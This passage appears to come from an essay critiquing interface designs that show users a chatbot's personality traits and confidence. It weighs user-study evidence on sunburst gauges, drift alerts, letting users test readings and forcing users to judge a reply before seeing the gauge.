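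Huang and colleagues cite research in which showing people a model's token probabilities helped bring their confidence closer to the model's. That supports showing how sure a model is of its answer, but it doesn't show how people would respond to uncertainty about the gauge itself, which the user studies didn't test.

A display could also reveal detail in stages, so that a beginner sees a simple picture and can ask for more. The sunbursts already do this to a small extent, since hovering over a wedge brings up a definition and a percentage. But the percentage makes the reading more precise but no more accurate. A more useful second stage would explain how the designers measured the trait, how well the measurement did in tests and where it tends to fail. Karny and colleagues tested the parts of their moving display together because they first wanted to know whether the whole design worked.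 Their results therefore can't show whether the pop-ups, the drift panel or the cues helped on their own.

The paper mentions no minimum change for triggering the "Behavioral Swing" message and pulsing outline, so one trait gets them even if all six barely move. Users could come to think that the chatbot's personality is constantly changing. A threshold would be easy to add, and comparing the display with and without one would show whether it helps.

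Letting users test a reading has the most support so far, but the evidence mainly shows that people will do it. TalkTuner's users changed their profiles and compared the answers, and two-thirds of PatchLens users wrote their own prompts. Neither study shows that testing led people to more accurate conclusions. A single comparison can mislead them, because a chatbot's answers vary even when nothing has changed. Suppose a user changes one setting and gets a shorter itinerary. If the tool then ran each setting ten times and got short itineraries in five runs with the old setting and six with the new one, the user would see that the first result was weak evidence that the setting affects length.

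Huang and colleagues also recommend cognitive forcing functions, steps that make people stop and think before they accept an explanation. Earlier research on AI explanations found that these steps can reduce over-reliance. Explanations also worked particularly well when people had asked for them or when a system had surprised them. Karny and colleagues suggested reminders to think critically about the sunburst but didn't test them. A stronger version would hide the gauge until the user had rated the reply. Participant P224 would then have rated the chatbot as kind before seeing a negative empathy score, and the display could have prompted P224 to check whether the next few replies supported the rating or the score.
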